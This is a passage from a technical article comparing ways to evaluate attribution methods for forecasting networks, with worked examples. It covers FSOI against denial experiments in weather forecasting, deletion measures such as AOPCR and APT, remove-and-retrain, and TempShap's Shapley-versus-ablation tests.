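The shift makes physical sense, because weather from far away has time to arrive within four days. But the four-day figures are less reliable than the others. Healy and colleagues consider FSOI valid only up to 48 hours in ECMWF's physics-based system, because it relies on a linear approximation. GraphDOP's derivatives are exact at each starting state, but two derivatives may still approximate a nonlinear response poorly. Comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in error would show how much this affects the scores.

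Bias in the network can also distort the scores. GraphDOP's forecasts for northern Canada were a few tenths of a degree too cold. A reading colder than the forecast reinforced this bias and was more likely to be scored as harmful, even if the thermometer was accurate.

### Why denial and FSOI disagree

An observation's FSOI score measures its contribution while all the others are present, whereas a denial experiment measures what happens after the system has adjusted to its loss. Suppose the true temperature is 14 °C, the background is 10 °C, and two thermometers both read 14 °C. If the forecast is the average of the two readings, the thermometers reduce the squared error from 16 to 0, and each gets an FSOI score of 8. If one fails and the system substitutes the background for its reading, the forecast is 12 °C and the squared error rises by 4. If the system uses only the other thermometer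 instead, the error does not rise.

Assimilation systems adjust in a similar way, by giving more weight to the remaining data. Healy and colleagues therefore warn that removing a class of observations that accounts for 20% of the total FSOI would not necessarily raise the error by 20%. *Observation Impact Metrics In Nwp* (2021) reports that FSOI usually shows a greater impact for a type of observation than denial does. Denial could show the greater impact for a network such as AI-DOP, which adjusts badly to gaps. Laloyaux and colleagues suggest denial experiments as a follow-up but had not run any, so there is not yet a direct comparison for GraphDOP.

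Denial experiments and FSOI can give opposite results on whether an observation helps. Healy and colleagues describe cases in which an assimilation system gives one type of data too much weight. Forecasts then improve when those data are withheld, yet FSOI shows an especially large benefit from them. They prefer denial experiments for deciding whether to use a new instrument and use FSOI mainly for diagnosis.

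FSOI is more useful than a denial experiment when there are too few observations for withholding them to have a detectable effect. In 2020, each surface report from the Pacific islands had more than four times the impact of one from the United States or Europe. But withholding a handful of island stations would barely change the global error, and the change could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

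## Tests of ablation against other attribution methods

Two methods can score the same inputs differently, as denial experiments and FSOI can for weather observations, and there is usually no correct answer to check them against. Researchers compare attribution methods in two main ways.

In a planted-signal test, researchers generate data in which known inputs determine the target, train a network on the data, and check whether each method gives those inputs the highest scores. Ablation and integrated gradients did equally well on one such test, the benchmark of artificial sea-surface temperature maps. The main difficulty is that the network may have learned something other than the planted signal, in which case a method that describes the network accurately will appear to be wrong.

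A deletion test works on real data because it doesn't require knowing in advance which inputs matter. Researchers remove inputs from a trained network in the order an attribution method ranks them, and they judge the ranking to be better if the forecast changes or the error rises faster. But something has to replace the removed inputs, so the choice of substitute affects the test as well as the attribution scores.

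### Two measures for forecasts

Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2021), in *Evaluation of interpretability methods for multivariate time series forecasting*, adapted two deletion measures from classification. The area over the perturbation curve for regression, or AOPCR, is the average change in the forecast as the $K$ highest-ranked inputs are removed one after another:

$$\text{AOPCR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus 1:k})\big],$$

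where $x_{\setminus 1:k}$ is the input without its top $k$ values. The ablation percentage threshold, or APT, is the smallest share of the $d$ inputs whose removal moves the forecast by more than a fraction $\alpha$. For inputs that raise the forecast, it is

$$\text{APT} = \min\Big\{\tfrac{k}{d} : f(x_{\setminus 1:k}) < (1-\alpha)\,f(x)\Big\}.$$

If the forecast never moves that far, the APT is 100%. A good ranking has a high AOPCR and a low APT.

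Suppose a juice network has only two inputs, temperature and promotion. It uses the earlier temperature formula and adds 40 cartons for a promotion, so it forecasts 168 cartons for a promoted week at 32 °C. The analyst replaces the promotion with "no promotion", and the temperature with either the annual mean of 12 °C or the summer mean of 28 °C.

| Substitute for temperature | Removed first | Drop after one and two removals | AOPCR | APT at 10% |
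|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | Temperature | 56, 96 | 76 | 50% |
| 12 °C | Promotion | 40, 96 | 68 | 50% |
| 28 °C | Temperature | 16, 56 | 36 | 100% |
| 28 °C | Promotion | 40, 56 | 48 | 50% |

Temperature ranks first when ablation substitutes the annual mean, and the promotion ranks first when it substitutes the summer mean. Each ranking scores higher on the test that uses its own substitute, although both describe the same network correctly. When $K = 1$, no other method can score higher than ablation with the test's substitute, because the AOPCR is then the leave-one-out score.

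The same circularity appears in published tests. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained a network's predictions of whether older men would die within 15 years. They computed one set of scores against a baseline of the general population and another against other older men. The second set did much better in a deletion test that replaced inputs with the average for older men. The paper reasonably presents this as evidence that the second set better answers a question about older men, but a test that used the general population's average could well have favoured the first set.

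### A benchmark with 70 artificial datasets

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested ten attribution methods, including ablation, on networks that classify time series. Each series had 50 variables and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. In most datasets, the researchers added 1 to every value in a block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The remaining cells contained only background variation. They made 70 datasets by varying the block and the process that generated the series, and trained four architectures.

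The tests measured precision, the share of high scores that fell on informative cells, and recall, the share of informative cells that got high scores. No method was clearly better than the others, and in many cases the methods did little better than a random ranking. The network's architecture affected the results more than the choice of method did. Most methods found the right time steps but then gave high scores to nearly every variable at those steps. The results for ablation appear only in charts, without an overall rank.

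Ismail and colleagues separated time from variables by scoring each time step first, then each variable, and multiplying the results. WinTSR later did much the same. For one convolutional network, this raised the plain gradient's combined score for precision and recall from 0.33 to 0.40 when the block stayed in one place, and from 0.23 to 0.34 when it moved.

They also ran a deletion test, in which they replaced the highest-scoring cells with fresh values from the process that had generated the series. The two tests disagreed about the three standard methods in their table for that network:

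| Method (block in one place) | Precision and recall (higher is better) | Area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 68.3 |
| Gradient | 0.331 | 64.9 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.294 | 64.0 |

The method that best located the planted block did worst in the deletion test. Ismail and colleagues conclude that a steep fall in accuracy does not show that a method has found the right inputs.

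Their planted signals also have a weakness, because a network could classify the series from only a few of the informative cells. In the datasets with large blocks, at least 875 cells, more than 35% of the total, were informative. When the background is random noise with variance 1, averaging $n$ informative cells classifies a series correctly with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Three cells give 95.8%, and the researchers reported results for networks with an accuracy above 95%. A network could reach that accuracy while ignoring nearly the whole block, and an accurate attribution would then have very low recall. Low precision is better evidence of an inaccurate attribution, since the cells outside the block carried no information about the class.

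### Sales, electricity and glucose forecasts

Ozyegen and colleagues tested attributions on real forecasting problems, using data on household electricity use, sales at Rossmann drug stores and Walmart, and the blood glucose of six people with diabetes. For each dataset they trained a feed-forward network, an LSTM (a network that reads a series step by step) and a set of boosted decision trees. They compared ablation, which they call "omission", with fast approximations of SHAP and a random ranking. They removed the top ten inputs for the AOPCR and used a 10% threshold for the APT.

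The tests covered inputs that raise the forecast separately from those that lower it, so each model has eight comparisons per measure. The table shows how often SHAP or ablation with the training mean did better.

| Model | AOPCR: SHAP | AOPCR: ablation | APT: SHAP | APT: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 6 | 2 | 4 (2 ties) | 2 |
| LSTM | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Decision trees | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

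SHAP came first overall and ablation second, well ahead of the random ranking. SHAP's lead over ablation was often small for neural networks. For glucose forecasts from the LSTM, the AOPCR for inputs that raise the forecast was 0.0793 with SHAP and 0.0787 with ablation. Ozyegen and colleagues suggest that ablation might be preferable for the feed-forward network because it is simpler and about as accurate.

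The ranking of the methods could also reverse between two networks trained on the same data. On Rossmann sales, SHAP's AOPCR for inputs that raise the forecast was nearly twice that of ablation for the feed-forward network (0.103 against 0.052), but ablation scored well above SHAP for the LSTM (0.050 against 0.031). The test may have slightly favored SHAP because it replaced removed inputs with random draws from the data, which is closer to SHAP's sampled baselines than to the single mean that ablation used.

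How well the network was trained also seems to matter. In an earlier version of the study, *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2020), ablation was barely better than chance for the feed-forward network. Lowering its Rossmann forecast by 10% required altering 81% of the inputs in ablation's order and 84% in random order. By the 2021 version, the researchers had tuned the network's settings, and the figures were 16% and 32%.

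They also tried replacing each value with its average over the current window instead of the whole series, which did worse in almost every case. One likely reason is that four of the ten Walmart inputs, such as the store's size and type, never change within a window, so they equal their baseline and always score zero.

### Contributions that cancel

Ozyegen and colleagues separated positive from negative contributors, which avoids a problem that *TIMING* raised in 2025. If a test removes both kinds together, their effects cancel. Suppose a promotion adds 20 cartons to a forecast and a high price subtracts 20. Removing the top two inputs leaves the forecast unchanged if a ranking correctly puts these two first, but lowers it by 20 if the ranking puts the promotion first and a trivial input second. The test therefore penalises methods for finding important inputs of both signs. *TIMING* proposes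 adding up the absolute change at each removal, which would give 40 for the correct ranking.

Chen and colleagues also test positive and negative contributions separately, because otherwise it is unclear which way the output should move. Tomioka and Yoshimura (2026) do not separate them in *PatchDecomp*, which presents a network that divides its forecast among blocks of past and future data. They rank the blocks by the absolute size of their contributions, replace the top 5–15% with the mean, and measure the absolute change in the forecast. The effects of replacing positive and negative blocks together can cancel within the forecast, and taking the absolute value afterwards does not undo this.

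PatchDecomp had a higher AOPCR than the Temporal Fusion Transformer on all five electricity markets tested. However, this comparison removes inputs from two different networks. A network that reacts strongly to any missing data will have a higher AOPCR than a robust one, even if their explanations are equally good. PatchDecomp's ranking also did better than random removal from the same network, which is a more informative comparison.

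### Remove and retrain

An ordinary deletion test can give a network inputs unlike its training data, so a fall in accuracy may not mean that the removed inputs mattered. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid this problem. The researchers delete the highest-ranked inputs from every example, train a new network on what remains, and measure its accuracy. They repeat this with larger shares of the inputs deleted, training five networks for each setting. In a check on artificial data, accuracy held steady until the test had removed 75% of the inputs and began removing the informative ones.

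Unlike an ordinary deletion test, ROAR retrains the model after removing inputs, as LOCO does, so accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant input is gone. *GANMEX* (2020), which generates realistic images to use as baselines, notes that ROAR evaluates a series of new models and therefore indicates more about which features matter in the dataset. In the paper's own ROAR test, occlusion (the image version of ablation) with these generated baselines gave the best result.

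Methods that describe a network well can therefore score badly on ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to small photographs. With integrated gradients and two other methods, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. The retrained networks evidently needed only the remaining 30%, but the original network may still have relied on the removed pixels.

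Ozyegen and colleagues ran a related test in the opposite direction, retraining their decision trees on only the ten highest-ranked inputs. On Rossmann sales, the normalised error was 0.134 with SHAP's ten inputs and 0.132 with ten chosen by the F statistic, which measures association with the target without using the model. On glucose, the F statistic's inputs again gave a slightly lower error. Since a score computed without the model can do best in a test that involves retraining, a good result in such a test is weak evidence that a score describes the model.

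Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show this more directly. They altered attribution maps without using the network or the data, which cannot add information about how the network decides. The altered maps often did better in ROAR because it is biased towards blurry maps. This bias appeared on all three image datasets they used. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had found the same with its own method, whose ROAR results improved after smoothing.

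Forecasting data probably have the same bias, because a retrained network can fill in scattered missing hours more easily than long gaps. Smoothing the scores over time turns scattered deletions into long gaps, so it should make accuracy fall faster even if the smoothed scores describe the original network less well.

### TempShap on near-identical inputs

TempShap (Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison for forecasting. In several tests with planted signals, its cell-by-cell Shapley scores for the forecast error correctly identified the time steps that mattered and reproduced an influence that faded by 15% with each step of the forecast horizon. In a game small enough to solve exactly, with 12 cells and 4,096 combinations, the estimated centre of the signal matched the exact answer of 2.54, close to the planted 2.5.

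These results don't show that Shapley values work better than ablation, though. Shuffling one cell at a time also located the planted periods. Another test compared the scores with the exact Shapley values of a linear network's forecasts, and leave-one-out scores would have matched those values too.

The methods gave different results when inputs were redundant. Zhao and colleagues generated eight variables, two of which were equally noisy copies of the signal behind the target. They measured how much the squared error rose when they removed both copies together, then calculated what share of that increase each method attributed to the pair. The table gives averages over ten random seeds.

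| Correlation between the copies | Leave-one-out | Cell-level Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 104% |
| 0.80 | 42% | 109% |
| 0.20 | 84% | 72% |

The 50% matches the algebraic prediction for a network that splits its weight equally between identical inputs. At a correlation of 0.20, the results varied so much between seeds that the difference means little. The test measures scores against a joint ablation score, so an analyst who suspected that the two inputs were redundant could get exactly 100% by removing both.

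The 104% depends on treating each cell as a separate player. When Zhao and colleagues treated each of the eight variables as one player and solved that game exactly, the pair received 347% of its joint value, split unevenly between the two copies in a way that changed from seed to seed. They suggest this may be because the game involves different combinations of inputs, or because removing a variable's whole history while its near-copy stays creates an input far from the training data. Efficiency allows such a result because it fixes the total for all the players but not the share that any group receives. Exact Shapley values can therefore misstate the importance of redundant inputs by more than ablation does.

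### TempShap's deletion tests

Zhao and colleagues then ran deletion tests on real weather, electricity-transformer and exchange-rate data. They trained an LSTM, a transformer and a linear network called DLinear on each dataset with three random seeds, for 27 runs. They ranked the cells using 24 stretches of data and deleted them in steps of 10% on another 24.

Their measure starts from $U_j$, the network's remaining performance after step $j$, where 1 is the performance with all inputs and 0 the performance with every cell replaced. The score is a weighted sum of the falls:

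$$S = \sum_j 0.8^{\,j-1}\,(U_{j-1}-U_j).$$

The earlier performance drops, the more the drop adds to $S$. If performance drops to zero at the first step and stays there, $S$ is 1, and if it declines evenly over ten steps, $S$ is 0.45. $S$ can exceed 1 if the remaining inputs make the forecast worse than having no inputs.

The researchers first replaced deleted cells with the training mean. They then repeated the test with the same rankings but used conditional replacement, based on a joint normal distribution fitted to the training data.

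| Ranking | Median $S$, mean replacement | Runs better than leave-one-out | Median $S$, conditional replacement | Runs better than leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.93 | 26 of 27 | 0.10 | 11 of 27 |
| Shapley, ignoring signs | 0.90 | 16 of 27 | 0.27 | 21 of 27 |
| PAX-TS | 0.90 | 16 of 27 | 0.21 | 16 of 27 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.89 | – | 0.22 | – |

Shapley rankings almost always won under mean replacement but lost more often than they won under conditional replacement. Against PAX-TS, which makes small changes to each input instead of removing it, they won 24 times under mean replacement and 3 times under conditional replacement. Two other ways of estimating Shapley values showed the same reversal.

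Zhao and colleagues say Shapley values do better under mean replacement because they account for redundancy and have signs. The difference in signs can be seen in a linear network. Let $q_i$ be the amount that input $i$ adds to the forecast relative to its baseline, and $Q$ the sum of these amounts. If the forecast is exactly right, the leave-one-out error score is $q_i^2$ and the Shapley value for the error is $q_iQ$. Only the Shapley value can be negative, and it is negative for any input that pushes the forecast in the opposite direction to the total.

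Suppose the baseline forecast is 100 cartons and the actual forecast, which turns out to be correct, is 110.

| Input | Effect on forecast | Leave-one-out error score | Shapley value for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | +20 | 400 | 200 |
| High price | −15 | 225 | −150 |
| Warm weather | +5 | 25 | 50 |

In leave-one-out order, the forecast falls from 110 to 90, rises to 105 when the high price is removed, and ends at 100. In Shapley order, the weather is removed second, so the forecast falls to 85 before returning to 100. $S$ is 1.48 for the first order and 2.44 for the second. None of these inputs is redundant. The Shapley ranking scores higher because it removes inputs of one sign first, while leave-one-out mixes inputs of opposite sign whose effects cancel, as *TIMING* warned.

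The results for DLinear fit this explanation. On the weather data, its average $S$ was 1.95 with Shapley values, 0.85 with their absolute values, and 0.90 with leave-one-out. So the signs seem to account for the whole advantage of Shapley values over leave-one-out. They matter less for the transformer on the same data, where the three figures were 0.80, 0.62 and 0.60.

Zhao and colleagues leave the reversal under conditional replacement as an open problem. A plausible reason is that the test fills gaps from the remaining cells, so deleting a cell does harm only if the others cannot supply the missing information. A signed ranking deletes cells with negative scores last, and many of these may be near-copies of the cells already deleted. Ranking by absolute score deletes both kinds early, which would explain why it did best.

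Poor substitute values do not explain the reversal. In a check on one seed, the conditional estimates were less accurate than the plain mean in 22 of 72 cases on the electricity-transformer data and in none on the other two datasets. Even without the transformer data, the Shapley rankings beat leave-one-out in only 5 of 18 runs.

Both tests used the same network and rankings, so the reversal comes entirely from the choice of substitute. A deletion test measures how well a ranking predicts the damage from one particular kind of removal, so it cannot show that one attribution method is more faithful in general. The first result is relevant to a chain whose software fills a broken data feed with the mean, and the second to a chain whose software estimates the missing values from other feeds.

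### What a convincing test would include

A leave-one-out score is correct by definition for the single removal it measures, so repeating that removal does not test the score. A useful test would check whether the score predicts other effects, such as the same input's effect in later weeks, or the effect of using a different substitute or removing several inputs together.

Planted signals are most useful when the researchers also know what the network does with them. They could set the weights of a small network by hand or use a linear one. The inputs could include some that are nearly identical, some that can substitute for each other and some with opposite effects. Values at neighbouring time steps should be as similar as they are in real records, unlike those in TempShap's artificial series.

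The TempShap results strongly support using at least two substitutes in deletion tests on real data, including one that none of the competing scores used, and checking the accuracy of the conditional estimates. Positive and negative contributors need separate tests. Every method should explain the same networks, and the comparison should include a random ranking and a smoothed copy of each set of scores. If a smoothed copy does better than the original, the test is probably responding to the shape of the deletions rather than to what the network uses.

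Zhao and colleagues report odds of less than one in a million that 26 wins in 27 runs arose by chance, but the runs come from nine combinations of dataset and network, each trained three times. Runs that share a dataset and an architecture are likely to agree, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies, and adding datasets would strengthen it more than adding seeds.

If researchers plan to use the score to decide whether to drop an input permanently, they should also compare it with the input's LOCO score.
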